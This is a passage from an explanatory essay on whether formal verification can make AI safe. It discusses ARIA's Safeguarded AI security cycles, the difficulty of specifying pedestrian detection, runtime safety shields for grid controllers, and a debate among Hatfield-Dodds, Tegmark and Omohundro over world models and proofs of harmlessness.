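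ARIA later dropped the second phase of this work and made software security the main focus. ARIA says it did this because AI has made cyberattacks a more urgent danger, and it doesn't say that physical systems proved too hard to specify. Still, the new targets are easier to specify. ARIA had noted in 2024 that verified software hardly needs a separate world model. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now depend on. Whoever writes its specification has to say which messages may pass, and can do that without mentioning voltages or aircraft. But the firewall would also let through a disastrous command from an authorised operator.

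ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the £20 million call for security projects, warns that a specification may be incomplete and overlook real ways to attack a system. ARIA therefore wanted an independent team of attackers. The builders spend six weeks writing and proving a component, the attackers have a week to break it, and the eighth week is for reviewing the result and the next target. If the attackers get in despite a valid proof, the fault must lie in the specification, the assumptions or some unverified part, as it did for the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Repeating this cycle many times could provide the counts of specification errors that the field mostly lacks.

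ARIA is funding eight projects and planned to start the first cycle in September 2026, so most results so far come from the earlier work on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. A group at Oxford wants to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries so that they support the grid. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs: a training method that takes account of the network's limits, and a demonstration that AI data centres could help to steady the grid by varying their power use. Neither output is a controller that comes with a proof. Ammann concedes in a letter inviting applications, SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

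### When nobody can write the rule

Engineers can state what a battery controller must do in terms of energy and voltage, even if the controller is a neural network. They also use neural networks for tasks where nobody can state the rule, such as recognising a pedestrian. The requirement that a car must not hit people is easy to write, but the car's computer receives pixels, and one high-definition colour image contains about 50 million bits. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a person. With such a formula, the car would not need the network.

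Developers use labelled photographs instead, which work like the examples of correct outputs that Lahiri uses to test specifications. The photographs cover only the situations that somebody captured, and the people who label them have to decide whether to count a person on a poster or a person in a wheelchair half hidden by a van.

Some properties of such a network are easy to state. For example, making an image slightly brighter should not change the network's output. But if the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, this property requires it to miss the same pedestrian in the brighter one.

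Existing rules for human drivers and pilots don't supply the missing definitions, because they rely on human judgement. In Britain, the Road Traffic Act 1988 defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that standard after a crash, but an engineer would have to turn it into speeds and distances before proving that a system meets it. ICAO's procedures at the time of the Überlingen collision also left pilots to use their "best judgement".

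One way to avoid the problem is to let the network propose actions and have simpler software reject the dangerous ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) tests this on simulated grids. Before each action, a safety layer simulates the short-term effects and rejects the action if a line would overheat, part of the grid would be cut off from the rest, or an overload would get out of control. Engineers can write these rules without knowing how the network chooses its actions.

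A short simulation is weaker than a proof, because an action might pass it and still drain a battery that the town will need in the evening. Ammann describes a stronger arrangement, in which a monitor can switch control to a backup controller and a proof covers the combined system.

Both designs suit a grid because sensors measure current and voltage directly. A safety layer in a car would need the locations of pedestrians, and it would probably get them from another neural network. It would be easier to specify that the car must brake for every solid object its laser scanner detects, but the car would then brake for a drifting plastic bag.

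### Whether a world model can be good enough

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) first objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for verification tools. Proofs that treat a computer's numbers as exact can also be wrong. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0. This is a serious obstacle for language models, but less so for controllers as small as the ACAS Xu networks.

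Large neural networks are hard to verify, so in the talk *Provably Safe AI* the physicist Max Tegmark proposes training a network to do a task and then having another AI extract what it learned as ordinary code. In a small demonstration, researchers trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automatic method to turn it into a Python program. They then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those not used in training.

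The proof was possible because mathematicians had already defined addition. A pedestrian detector converted into Python might be easier to read, but there would still be no definition of a pedestrian to check it against. Tegmark has a person write the specification, an AI build the tool and the proof, and a checker of only 350 lines confirm the proof. He does not explain how the person would know that the specification was complete.

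Critics also dispute the world model. Hatfield-Dodds says that people who prove an AI safe relative to a world model have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they must now show that the model matches the world, and would rather they studied the possible threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules from which to build such a model.

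Omohundro disagrees with Dickson about physics, arguing that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary life and that engineers have reliable models for their own fields. People are already writing some of this knowledge in Lean, and AI could write much more. Omohundro also points out that nobody needs to verify every possible system, because engineers can design new ones to be provable.

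Omohundro may be right about the laws of physics, but they help less than this suggests. Nobody has worked out from particle physics alone how water freezes, so engineers rely on approximations and measurements that hold only under certain conditions. Even with perfect physics, a grid operator would still need to find out what is connected to the grid. ARIA's 2024 call lists keeping network models up to date as a separate task, and mentions new rooftop solar panels. A model that omits thousands of these panels will give wrong answers, however well engineers understand how they work.

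Designing for proof is the more useful part of Omohundro's reply. If every new panel had to report itself to the operator, it would be much easier to keep the model accurate. The rule would also create what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, because installers would have to follow it.

### Proving that something is harmless

Hatfield-Dodds says that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even then, somebody would still have to decide what "safe for humans" means, because a virus that barely affects a healthy adult may kill someone with a weak immune system. A machine could instead prove that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known dangers, which is easy to specify but would not stop a new danger.

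Software has the same difficulty. To prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, an engineer needs to describe only the program and the computer it runs on. Proving that it never harms any other computer on the internet would require describing all of those computers, including their undiscovered faults.

Omohundro's main aim, to protect particular pieces of infrastructure, is narrower and avoids much of this. For example, one might prove that a given class of attackers cannot extract a secret key. Such a guarantee is partial, but it is useful even if nobody can define everything an AI might do wrong. Like Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

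Tegmark and Hatfield-Dodds disagree more about whether verified tools could replace work on making general AI safe. Tegmark would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as governments ban the sale of drugs whose risks nobody has measured. Hatfield-Dodds expects people to keep using learned systems because they will continue to outperform explicit software at the tasks they do best. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a tool is easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having a robot carry out each answer. The tool could meet its specification every time, because the specification covers only single answers, not what the robot does with them.
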